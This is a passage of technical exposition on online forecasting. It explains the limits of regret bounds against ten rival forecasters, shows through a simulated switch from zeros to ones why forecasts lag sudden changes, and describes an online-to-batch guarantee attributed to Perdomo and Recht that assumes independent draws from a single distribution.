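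All these bounds are relative to a baseline. A small regret means that Forecaster does nearly as well as the best of the ten rivals, but even the best may be poor. For a string of random digits with as many ones as zeros, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated and has no regret compared with any other constant, but it does not help anyone guess a digit. The comparison with a fixed action also assumes that decisions do not influence the outcomes, since a different action might otherwise have led to a different sequence.

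The bounds hold on every sequence and at any time for the whole record so far, but they do not limit the error of the next forecast. In the K29 simulation, 1,000 zeros had driven the forecasts down just before 1,000 ones began. The program had corrected its earlier errors as intended, and nothing in the record indicated that the ones were coming.

Any claim about new cases has to assume that they resemble the old ones. Perdomo and Recht assume that all cases are independent draws from one distribution. Each past round produced a rule that turns information about a case into a forecast. They show that if a forecaster picks one of these rules at random and applies it to a new case, the expected loss exceeds the best rival's by at most the regret bound divided by the number of past cases. With ten rivals, 1,000 past cases and the log score, the excess is at most 0.0023. This bound no longer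 applies if the process changes after the last observation, however well the earlier forecasts matched the outcomes.
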